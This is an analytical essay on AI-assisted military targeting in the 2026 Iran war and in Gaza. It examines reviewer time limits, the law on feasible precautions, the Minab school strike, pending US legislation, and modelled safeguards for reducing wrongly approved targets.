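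In Gaza, some people familiar with the Israeli army's practices told the Post that automation had enabled the army to accept more civilian deaths by making it easy to generate large numbers of targets, including low-level militants. On 7 October 2023, military leaders ordered the army to attack fighters of every rank, so that choice did not come from the software. But the army could have carried out the order only very slowly if its staff had still built every target file by hand.

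A listed target that has not been struck can look like unfinished work. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* reports that Cooper told the White House in July 2026 that a possible next step was to return to major combat and strike the 20 percent of designated targets that US forces had not struck in the spring. If the 13,000 targets struck were the other 80 percent, about 3,250 were left. Yet Cooper also advised against continuing the more limited bombing then under way, so a commander can recommend a halt even when many listed targets remain.

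Strikes can also create demand for more targets, because each day of bombing uses up targets while the aircraft and crews remain available. Noah Sylvia of RUSI said in *AI at war in Iran* (RUSI, 2026) that the faster tempo had put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly.

When commanders run short of targets, they have an occasion to ask what further strikes would achieve. Software that refills the list removes that occasion. But running out of targets has never reliably stopped a war. In 2021 the fighting in Gaza ended about a day after Israel's air force ran out of targets, but in 2014 it went on for another month. Leaders can also widen the definition of a target to include sites such as power stations, which planners hardly need AI to find. Days after Cooper gave his advice, CBS News' *U.S., Israel preparing to bombard energy-related targets in Iran, sources say* reported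 plans to hit Iran's energy infrastructure, though nobody had yet made a final decision.

### Where the limit moves

When targets are plentiful, ammunition supply and planning time can limit how many a force strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery units which fire faster with Maven's help will quickly run out of ammunition unless the army also speeds up resupply. Aircraft are slower still, because the US military's standard process for planning a day's air missions takes 72 hours. The data that software would need to speed up resupply and air planning is often in slides and spreadsheets held by individual units.

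*Statement for the Record* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Central Command flew more than 10,200 sorties and made more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days. That is about 270 sorties a day and 1.3 strikes per sortie. At the same ratio, attacking the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly process would take almost 3,800 daily sorties, 14 times as many. The comparison is rough, since ships also fired missiles and many sorties dropped no bombs, but it shows how far Maven's reported capacity exceeded the pace of air strikes.

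Munitions are another limit. Stanley said the war had shown that the Pentagon needs a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its stocks. The scarcest weapons may be defensive. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly warned in July that a shortage of interceptors could leave US forces and allies less protected. Some targets are also out of reach even when their location is known. In Defense One's *‘Everybody is going underground’* (2026), Cooper asks Congress for more money to attack buried targets. Stanley's "biggest fear" was about computing power, because demand for AI had grown so fast.

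Lawyers and damage analysts are scarce too, but unlike a shortage of bombs, a shortage of reviewers doesn't prevent strikes, because a strike can go ahead after a lawyer has only glanced at the file. RUSI thinks it unlikely that an Israeli military lawyer rigorously examined every strike, given how many there were. The Post's sources said that before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender, and that the army reduced this to one when the war began. Some soldiers then attacked people without any confirmation, according to the same sources.

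Follow-up after strikes is just as easy to skip. In May, Cooper told senators that Central Command had one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, according to UPI's *U.S. Central Command chief*. He said there was no way to corroborate reports that strikes had damaged 22 schools and 17 medical facilities. By then his civilian-harm team had shrunk to one person. RUSI notes that without follow-up assessments to learn from, a model will repeat its errors and may get worse as conditions change.

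Faster targeting puts the most pressure on steps that a force can shorten without stopping the strikes, such as legal review. Planners will notice within hours if they run out of bombs, but it may take months for anyone to notice that legal review has become a formality.

### Whether tempo won the war against Iran

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon had a chance to test this claim in Iran a few weeks later.

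Cooper told the Senate that US forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. His statement gives strike counts for several kinds of target and the results he claims.

| Target | Strikes | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | over 2,000 | leadership vacuums, paralysis and confusion |
| Weapons factories | over 1,450 | over 85% of the missile, drone and naval industry damaged or destroyed |
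| Drone units and storage; missile storage and systems | about 1,250 | much of Iran's missiles, launchers and long-range drones destroyed or buried |
| Naval mines | over 700 | over 90% of more than 8,000 mines eliminated |

These categories account for about 5,400 of the 13,500 strikes. If the results are accurate, the campaign did serious damage that a slower one might not have done in the same time. Cooper cautioned that the results would not last without "continued vigilance", because Iran would try to rebuild as fast as it could.

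Some of the claims are disputed. The Post reported on a confidential CIA assessment that Iran had kept more than three-quarters of its mobile launchers and missiles. Cooper said the published numbers were wrong. The disagreement may partly be over what counts as a loss. In his statement, Cooper referred to missiles "destroyed or buried", and Iran could dig out an intact missile from behind a collapsed tunnel entrance. He also said the main reason Iranian attacks did less damage than Tehran had intended was the regional air defence network, not the strikes on launchers.

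Even eliminating 90 percent of 8,000 mines would leave 800, and shipowners may refuse to send tankers through a strait where they fear even a few. In May the Strait of Hormuz was closed, more than 1,500 vessels were trapped in the Gulf, and Iran still had its nuclear material. Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026) describes how, by July, a war that had begun over missiles and nuclear sites had become an open-ended fight for the strait.

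Two weeks of strikes around the strait followed. Cooper reported that they had greatly weakened Iran's ability to attack ships, but that US forces had mostly exhausted the designated targets and there was no point in continuing without a return to major combat. Even with AI, US forces faced the old problem of running out of targets without winning, and O'Connor compares Cooper's report with similar remarks by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan.

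Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies military AI, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, these systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but don't address whether striking more of them leads to strategic success. US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war, and his son then led the country. Scripps News' *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) found no way out in sight at the end of August. O'Connor reports that in late November Iran was still striking US forces in the region and the few tankers that risked the strait.

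Feldstein's criticism applies better to the politicians who declared victory than to the software. Former officials told Newsweek that the AI largely worked as programmed. Cooper defined the military task narrowly, as wrecking Iran's missile, drone and naval forces, and left out the nuclear programme that President Trump called the only thing that mattered. One war isn't enough to show that speed never wins wars, and more Americans might have died in a slower campaign than the 13 Cooper reported. But the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets on its first day and still did not produce the quick victory that would have justified accepting more mistakes for speed.

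### Why one force finds it hard to slow down

Suppose two rival forces can each choose long or short reviews of AI target suggestions. If both choose long reviews, neither gains an advantage. But each fears that the other will switch to short reviews and strike first, so both may switch. Both then make more mistakes, and neither is ahead. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that officials now treat delay in adopting military AI as a strategic risk in itself. Stanley said in September that "the way we've always done it is the most risky course of action."

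This argument for speed holds only where a few minutes could decide the outcome, as in a duel between missile batteries. It did not apply to the fixed sites on the first day's list in Iran, because a force could slow down for fixed targets without giving a rival any advantage. The strategy memo describes a race without distinguishing between these two cases.

Commanders, like reviewers, are probably more likely to be held responsible for a launcher that escapes than for foreign civilians killed by mistake. Under the January memo, an office that insisted on longer checks would also report slower cycles, which could count against it when officials allocate funding.

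A supplier acting alone has little more power. When Anthropic insisted on limits on the use of its model for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and cleared seven more companies for its classified networks. A company that demanded a minimum review time per target could expect similar treatment.

Two governments that agreed to slow down together would still find it hard to trust each other, because each could count the other's bombers by satellite but couldn't use one to check how long an officer spent reading a file.

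## What the law asks of reviewers, and proposals to keep review adequate

Most governments have accepted a rule on checking targets, but it sets no minimum time for the check. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges anyone who plans or approves an attack to take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective and not civilian. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the same duty binds them if it is part of customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. Wolf thinks it probably is, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, treats the point as settled.

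The word "feasible" makes this rule unusual. A commander may not deliberately bomb a market, however great the military disadvantage of sparing it, but may consider military disadvantages when deciding how much to check. Longer reviews have one, because the same staff get through fewer targets. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible, and therefore compulsory, when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. He notes that the two need not be proportionate in the way the rule on civilian harm demands. He doesn't say how to weigh lives against hours, so two honest commanders could apply his test to the same list and reach different answers.

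### Whether a fast campaign lowers the standard

Lawyers generally agree that an officer with five minutes to decide has to do only what is feasible in five minutes, but they disagree about what the law requires when the officer's own side caused the shortage of time. If feasibility depends only on the circumstances at the moment of decision, a fast campaign lowers the standard for everyone in it. The alternative view is that a commander who sets the pace must also provide the time and staff for checking.

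Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn about the first reading. The law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done. If campaigns at AI speed become normal, lawyers may come to accept hasty checks as reasonable, and the software would have weakened the standard that limits its use. The second reading has some support from the committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing. The committee wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets, which they can only do before the shooting starts.

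Wolf's test is useful here if we apply it to the schedule as well as to each strike. Soldiers may die if the attacker waits while a missile launcher is about to fire, but an extra hour of checking does very little harm when the targets are fixed sites that the attacker could have checked the week before. Time pressure from the enemy should therefore reduce how much checking counts as feasible far more than time pressure from a commander's own timetable does.

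Woodcock and Dorsey also argue more broadly that AI strains the structure of the law. The rules depend on people having a real opportunity to assess, verify and challenge information before an attack. Decision support systems shorten that opportunity, multiply the decisions, and filter what people see before they start thinking. Woodcock and Dorsey regard the delays that militaries try to remove as the time in which doubt and legal assessment happen. Their argument would hold even if the software made no mistakes. Their main example is weaker, since officials think technology was unlikely to have caused the Minab error. They also write that Grok generated 2,000 of the targets in Iran, whereas the Pentagon said in a sworn statement only that Grok contributed to the work.

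The law sets no minimum review time per target. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that no general set of measures applies to every strike, because what is feasible depends on the information, time and technical means available. A two-minute check of a tank in open desert may be lawful. Better tools also make more precautions feasible. If software can compare old and new pictures of 1,000 sites in an hour, a force that has it will struggle to argue that the comparison was impracticable.

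This reply is correct about the law, but militaries may not welcome it, because a force with better software would have to spend part of the time it saves on checking. Völkerrechtsblog adds that commanders who rely on such a system must assess how reliable it is.

### Precautions before a reviewer opens the file

Israel has argued that its staff verify targets in the same way with or without AI. Wolf agrees that the older precautions still apply, but he identifies others specific to the software, and people have to take many of them before a suggestion reaches a reviewer.

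Wolf divides the process into stages. First, someone decides which class of people or objects it is lawful to attack. Next, someone chooses whether people will sort candidates alone or with software, and which features to sort them by. The software and a reviewer then classify each candidate. If the force has to find a named person, it chooses a method and features again to identify and locate him. An error at any stage can kill civilians, so Wolf concludes that the duty to verify covers every stage.

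Soldiers are lawful targets because they are members of the armed forces, and a uniform is usually a reliable sign of membership. Lavender reportedly relied on much weaker signs, such as changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Several weak signs together can be strong evidence, but only measurement can show how strong that evidence is.

Wolf's first precaution is therefore to find out how often the system is wrong. Suppose a slower version of the software would halve the errors. If one in five of 1,000 suggestions is wrong, the slower version removes 100 wrong targets, which is worth a long delay. If one in 100 is wrong, it removes five, and whether to accept the delay depends more on what would be lost by waiting. A commander who doesn't know the error rate can't make this judgement. If the rate is extremely high and reviewers don't correct the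 errors, Wolf thinks the attacks may be indiscriminate, and an indiscriminate attack is unlawful however burdensome the remedy.

The reviewer can then either look at the system's own data and judge whether the suggestion seems right, or apply a test that the software hasn't used. Wolf doubts that anyone taking the first approach could retrace how the software combined its many features in the time available. Checking that a name on Lavender's list belonged to a man was an example of the second approach, though a weak one.

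### Responsibility for Minab and for decisions about groups

Wolf's test gives a fairly clear result for the school in Minab, because a check of recent pictures could have saved more than 150 people and would have delayed a strike on a building that could not move. Just Security likewise finds it hard to reconcile the use of data that were years out of date with the duty to do "everything feasible", since the change was visible in unclassified satellite pictures. It treats the failure to verify as a violation separate from the attack itself. The distinction matters because the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith mistake as a defence to the charge of attacking a civilian building, and a mistake is less reasonable if nobody checked. Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the two that followed, since the duty of care continues during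 an attack.

Whether anyone committed a crime is a separate question. According to Just Security, a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of that. It considers Article 92 of the US military code a more realistic basis for prosecution, which would require showing that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, argues by contrast that gross failures to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that in this case it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff at least accepted the risk.

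Both analyses predate the reports that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Those reports strengthen the case for dereliction of duty, because someone who dismisses a warning knows there is something to check. They add less to the case for intent, since a warning that data are old doesn't reveal that a building is a school. A prosecutor would also need to tie the failure to one person, and even insiders were unsure whose job was to update the entry.

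It is even harder to hold anyone responsible for decisions about whole groups of targets. If the duty covers every stage, as Wolf argues, it should apply to the person who picks the training data or lowers the cutoff score. An officer who lowers the cutoff to add 1,000 names would then have to estimate how many of them are wrong. Bo similarly says that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, and that failing to configure them properly would breach the duty to take precautions.

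But investigations usually start from one strike and work back to the officer who approved it. That officer may have followed a policy and seen only a high score. A US Senate bill by Adam Schiff would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements". The bill is about weapons, but the same wording in a rule on target lists would make a specific commander accountable for decisions that no one is clearly responsible for now.

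### Which rules cover decision support systems

No treaty prescribes how people should review AI target suggestions. CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where in the targeting process a military may use AI. Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of new weapons and methods of warfare, but lawyers debate whether decision support software counts as either.

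Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. A broader UN discussion of military AI is newer, and the ICRC stressed the need to verify targets in its April 2025 submission to it, which Wolf cites. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) shows that campaigners have also widened their attention from autonomous weapons to the digital tools Israel used in Gaza. Neither discussion has produced a binding rule on reviewing target suggestions.

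The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, whose latest published version dates from January 2023. It covers weapons, so it largely leaves out software that only proposes targets. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

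In January, Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That leaves the law as the main limit on how the models are used, so a lot depends on how the word "feasible" is interpreted.

Congress may change this through the annual defence bill. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the two chambers' versions as they stood in July:

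- The House version would make the Pentagon extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* confirms that this includes target development, and quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, who calls it a "big change".
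- The Senate version covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It would sort systems into two tiers by risk, train staff to question and override them, and create a record of failures.

The Senate committee also approved an amendment by Mark Kelly that would write the existing directive into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That alone would only protect the directive, which was written for weapons and does not cover target lists, so the House wording matters more for reviewers. The final text was still undecided in early December.

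Neither version would settle how much checking is enough. Just Security points out that the Senate proposals don't specify how much time or information an operator needs, don't address the pace of operations, and don't require reviews after strikes to which AI contributed. The 2026 defence act includes work on a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. But a model can pass an assessment and still produce more suggestions than its reviewers can handle.

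Another Senate proposal, by Elissa Slotkin, shows the problem with judging software by accuracy alone. It would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons if, among other conditions, their error rate was no higher than that of trained people. If Congress applied the same test to target lists, a system that was wrong 5 percent of the time, like the analysts it replaced, would pass. But if it suggested ten times as many targets, it would make ten times as many mistakes.

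### What the safeguards would change in one day

Suppose the hypothetical headquarters that receives 1,000 suggestions a day has 15 reviewers on duty at all times and keeps up by cutting each check from 30 minutes to 21.6. Fifty of the suggestions are wrong, 20 of them because of outdated database entries that nobody could detect by reading the file. With the same error-detection curve as before, 29 wrong targets pass review. The table shows how that number might change if the headquarters adopts one safeguard at a time.

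| Safeguard | Reviewer-hours a day | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 29 |
| Cap of 720 suggestions a day | 360 | 19 |
| Six more reviewers at work | 500 | 26 |
| Longer checks for occupied buildings, shorter for the rest | 360 | 33 |
| Recent picture for every suggestion | 443 | 19 |
| Recent picture for expired entries only | 377 | 19 |
| AI that looks for reasons to refuse | 396 | 15 |

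The results depend on invented error rates, so the reasons for the differences matter more than the ranking.

### Slower lists and more reviewers

A cap of 720 suggestions restores the 30-minute check, but it prevents mistakes mainly by shortening the list. The share of approved targets that are wrong falls only from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. The cap also leaves 266 correct suggestions unreviewed each day, and some of them may be launchers that later fire. Dropping the lowest-scoring suggestions first would reduce this loss.

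Commanders could evade a cap on suggestions per reviewer by counting a compound of six buildings as one target or by declaring an emergency. The cap could also turn into a quota, as Michael Schmitt warned about Israel's daily cap on how many civilians could be endangered. No armed force appears to have published a trial of a per-reviewer cap, and according to Just Security, the US military tends to resist limits on pace or scale. A cap tied to available reviewer-hours might meet less resistance, because a commander could raise it by adding staff.

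Adding staff reduces wrong approvals only slightly in this example. Keeping six more reviewers on duty takes 12 more people working 12-hour shifts, and wrong approvals fall only from 29 to 26, because spending longer on a file doesn't reveal which entries are outdated. If every error were visible in the file, the same extra staff would reduce wrong approvals from 16 to 10. Qualified people are also hard to find, as Jack Shanahan learned when he ran Project Maven.

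*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, suggests a less resource-intensive way to find reviewers, in which busy cells could pass some targets to other headquarters responsible for the same area. A commander can defeat either measure by filling posts with untrained people or by using the new capacity to justify generating more suggestions. In practice, Israel staffed its target centre heavily early in the Gaza war, while US Central Command cut its civilian-harm team.

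### Stricter review for riskier targets

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 suggestions are occupied buildings. The headquarters could spend an hour reviewing each of these and only 12 minutes on each of the other 800, without increasing total review hours. Total wrong approvals would rise from 29 to 33, because reviewers would miss more errors among the 800. But if errors are spread evenly, wrong approvals of occupied buildings would fall from about six to four. This could save many lives, so a commander shouldn't judge the policy by total wrong approvals.

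Lowrance and colleagues at the US Army War College propose a controller that would automatically decide which steps need a human check, based on the AI's confidence, the likely collateral damage and the commander's current tolerance for risk. A person would still authorise every strike. Their main aim is to prevent delays in processing thousands of targets during a war against another major power, and they accept that this brings more risk.

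The design can fail to protect civilians because an outdated entry can carry a high confidence score, and because a commander in a hurry can raise the risk setting just when reviewers are busiest. Any such scheme also depends on the estimate of who is inside. A house that the software lists as nearly empty would get the 12-minute check even if 50 people were sheltering there.

Militaries already sort targets by risk to some extent, as US forces do with optional vetting. In Gaza, by contrast, the length of each check reportedly depended on the target's military importance, so junior militants got the shortest checks even when they were at home with their families.

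### Second sources and expiry dates

Checking an independent source reveals errors that rereading the file cannot. In the example, a five-minute look at a recent picture exposes half of the outdated entries and removes ten wrong targets. This adds 83 hours of work and the cost of the pictures. Checking a second source for a named person may take far more work, since it can mean hours of listening to phone calls.

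Such rules exist, but forces have relaxed or ignored them, as Israel reportedly did with Lavender's predictions. US officers whose target data are outdated should consult imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to New York Times reporting cited by Völkerrechtsblog. Staff can also nominally satisfy a two-source rule by citing two feeds that copy the same database, so the rule should require them to record where each source got its information.

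In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency would be much use against a competitor like China, because the pace and scale would be far greater. His objection is reasonable for ships and mobile launchers, but planners have years to get a second picture of a fixed building.

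Expiry dates make checking against the second source much faster by showing reviewers where to use it. If all 20 outdated entries are among 200 that have passed their expiry date, reviewers need new pictures of only those 200. They remove the same ten wrong targets in 17 hours instead of 83. The correct targets among the 200 have to wait, but the delay matters little if they are fixed in place.

Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal US military rules already require staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that records went years without review. He also alleged that analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Regular revalidation is feasible, since reviewing 100,000 entries every five years, at five hours each, would occupy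 about 56 people full time.

A warning about an expired entry does nothing if a commander can click past it, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike. The software could instead block approval until someone attaches new evidence, and require a named senior officer to sign any exception. The expiry period should start on the date of the evidence, because otherwise someone could renew an entry just by opening and saving it. Even then, a three-year limit can miss a recent change, such as the opening of a clinic in Minab in 2025.

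### AI that looks for reasons to refuse

A separate program could check each suggestion for errors against recent images, public maps, school websites and the no-strike list. If it found half of all the errors, and reviewers were no worse at catching the rest, wrong approvals would fall to 15, the lowest number in the table. The program would also raise false alarms. If it flagged 5 percent of the correct suggestions, people would have about 70 flags a day to examine, or 36 hours of work at half an hour each.

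As with any second check, the program's benefit depends on its using different data from the first check. A force could evade this check by setting the program to flag almost nothing or by dismissing its flags in bulk. An enemy might exploit it by creating a website for a school that doesn't exist. That is one reason to have people examine the flags instead of letting the program reject targets by itself.

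Parts of this already exist, such as the pixel-by-pixel image comparison that US analysts can request. Running that comparison on every target by default would be a modest step. A Just Security article on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic argues that tools to strengthen civilian protection remain "de-prioritized and underfunded", so the obstacle may be lack of demand more than lack of technology.

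### Planted errors, logs and audits

These measures find few wrong targets directly, but they can show whether reviewers are catching them. The headquarters could plant 20 suggestions a day that it knows are wrong, which would take about seven reviewer-hours. If reviewers catch 16 of the 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. If they catch the same share of 140 planted errors over a week, the range narrows to about 73 to 86 percent. Epping and colleagues' experiments suggest that planted errors may also keep reviewers alert.

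Airports have long tested baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Armed forces could test target reviewers in a similar way by planting false targets among the suggestions, though none appears to have published such a trial. The software must remove every planted target before anyone can strike it, and a failure could be catastrophic. Commanders could also make the test meaningless by planting obvious errors, such as a tank in the middle of a lake.

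Logging review times is even easier, because software can record when a reviewer opens and approves a file. A log would have exposed the 20-second checks in Gaza within a day. But a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, so the log should also show which pictures and reports the reviewer opened and who dismissed which warnings. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Bo suggests tamper-resistant audit trails, but Just Security notes that the Senate bills give little guidance on what the records must contain. A log can also make reviews worse if superiors use it to find the slowest reviewers and hurry them, which is a real danger in a department that reports its cycle times every month.

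Congress could ask for some of these figures without passing a law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The median review time, the rejection rate and the number of bypassed warnings would be good to request, and the Pentagon could give them to cleared members in private if it considered them too sensitive to publish.

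Audits after strikes take the most time. If each takes five hours, auditing 100 of a day's approved targets would take 500 hours, more than the headquarters spent reviewing the whole list. The sample would contain about three wrong targets, compared with five if reviewers had caught nothing. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so auditors would need to combine results from several weeks.

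A force can avoid finding its mistakes by auditing only the cases it considers credible, or by declaring that it can't corroborate reports from the ground. The legal duty to investigate doesn't fully prevent this, because it applies to credible allegations of serious violations and not to a random sample of strikes. If Israel restored the follow-up checks it dropped for junior militants, its commanders would have the error rate they need to judge which precautions are feasible for the next list of targets.
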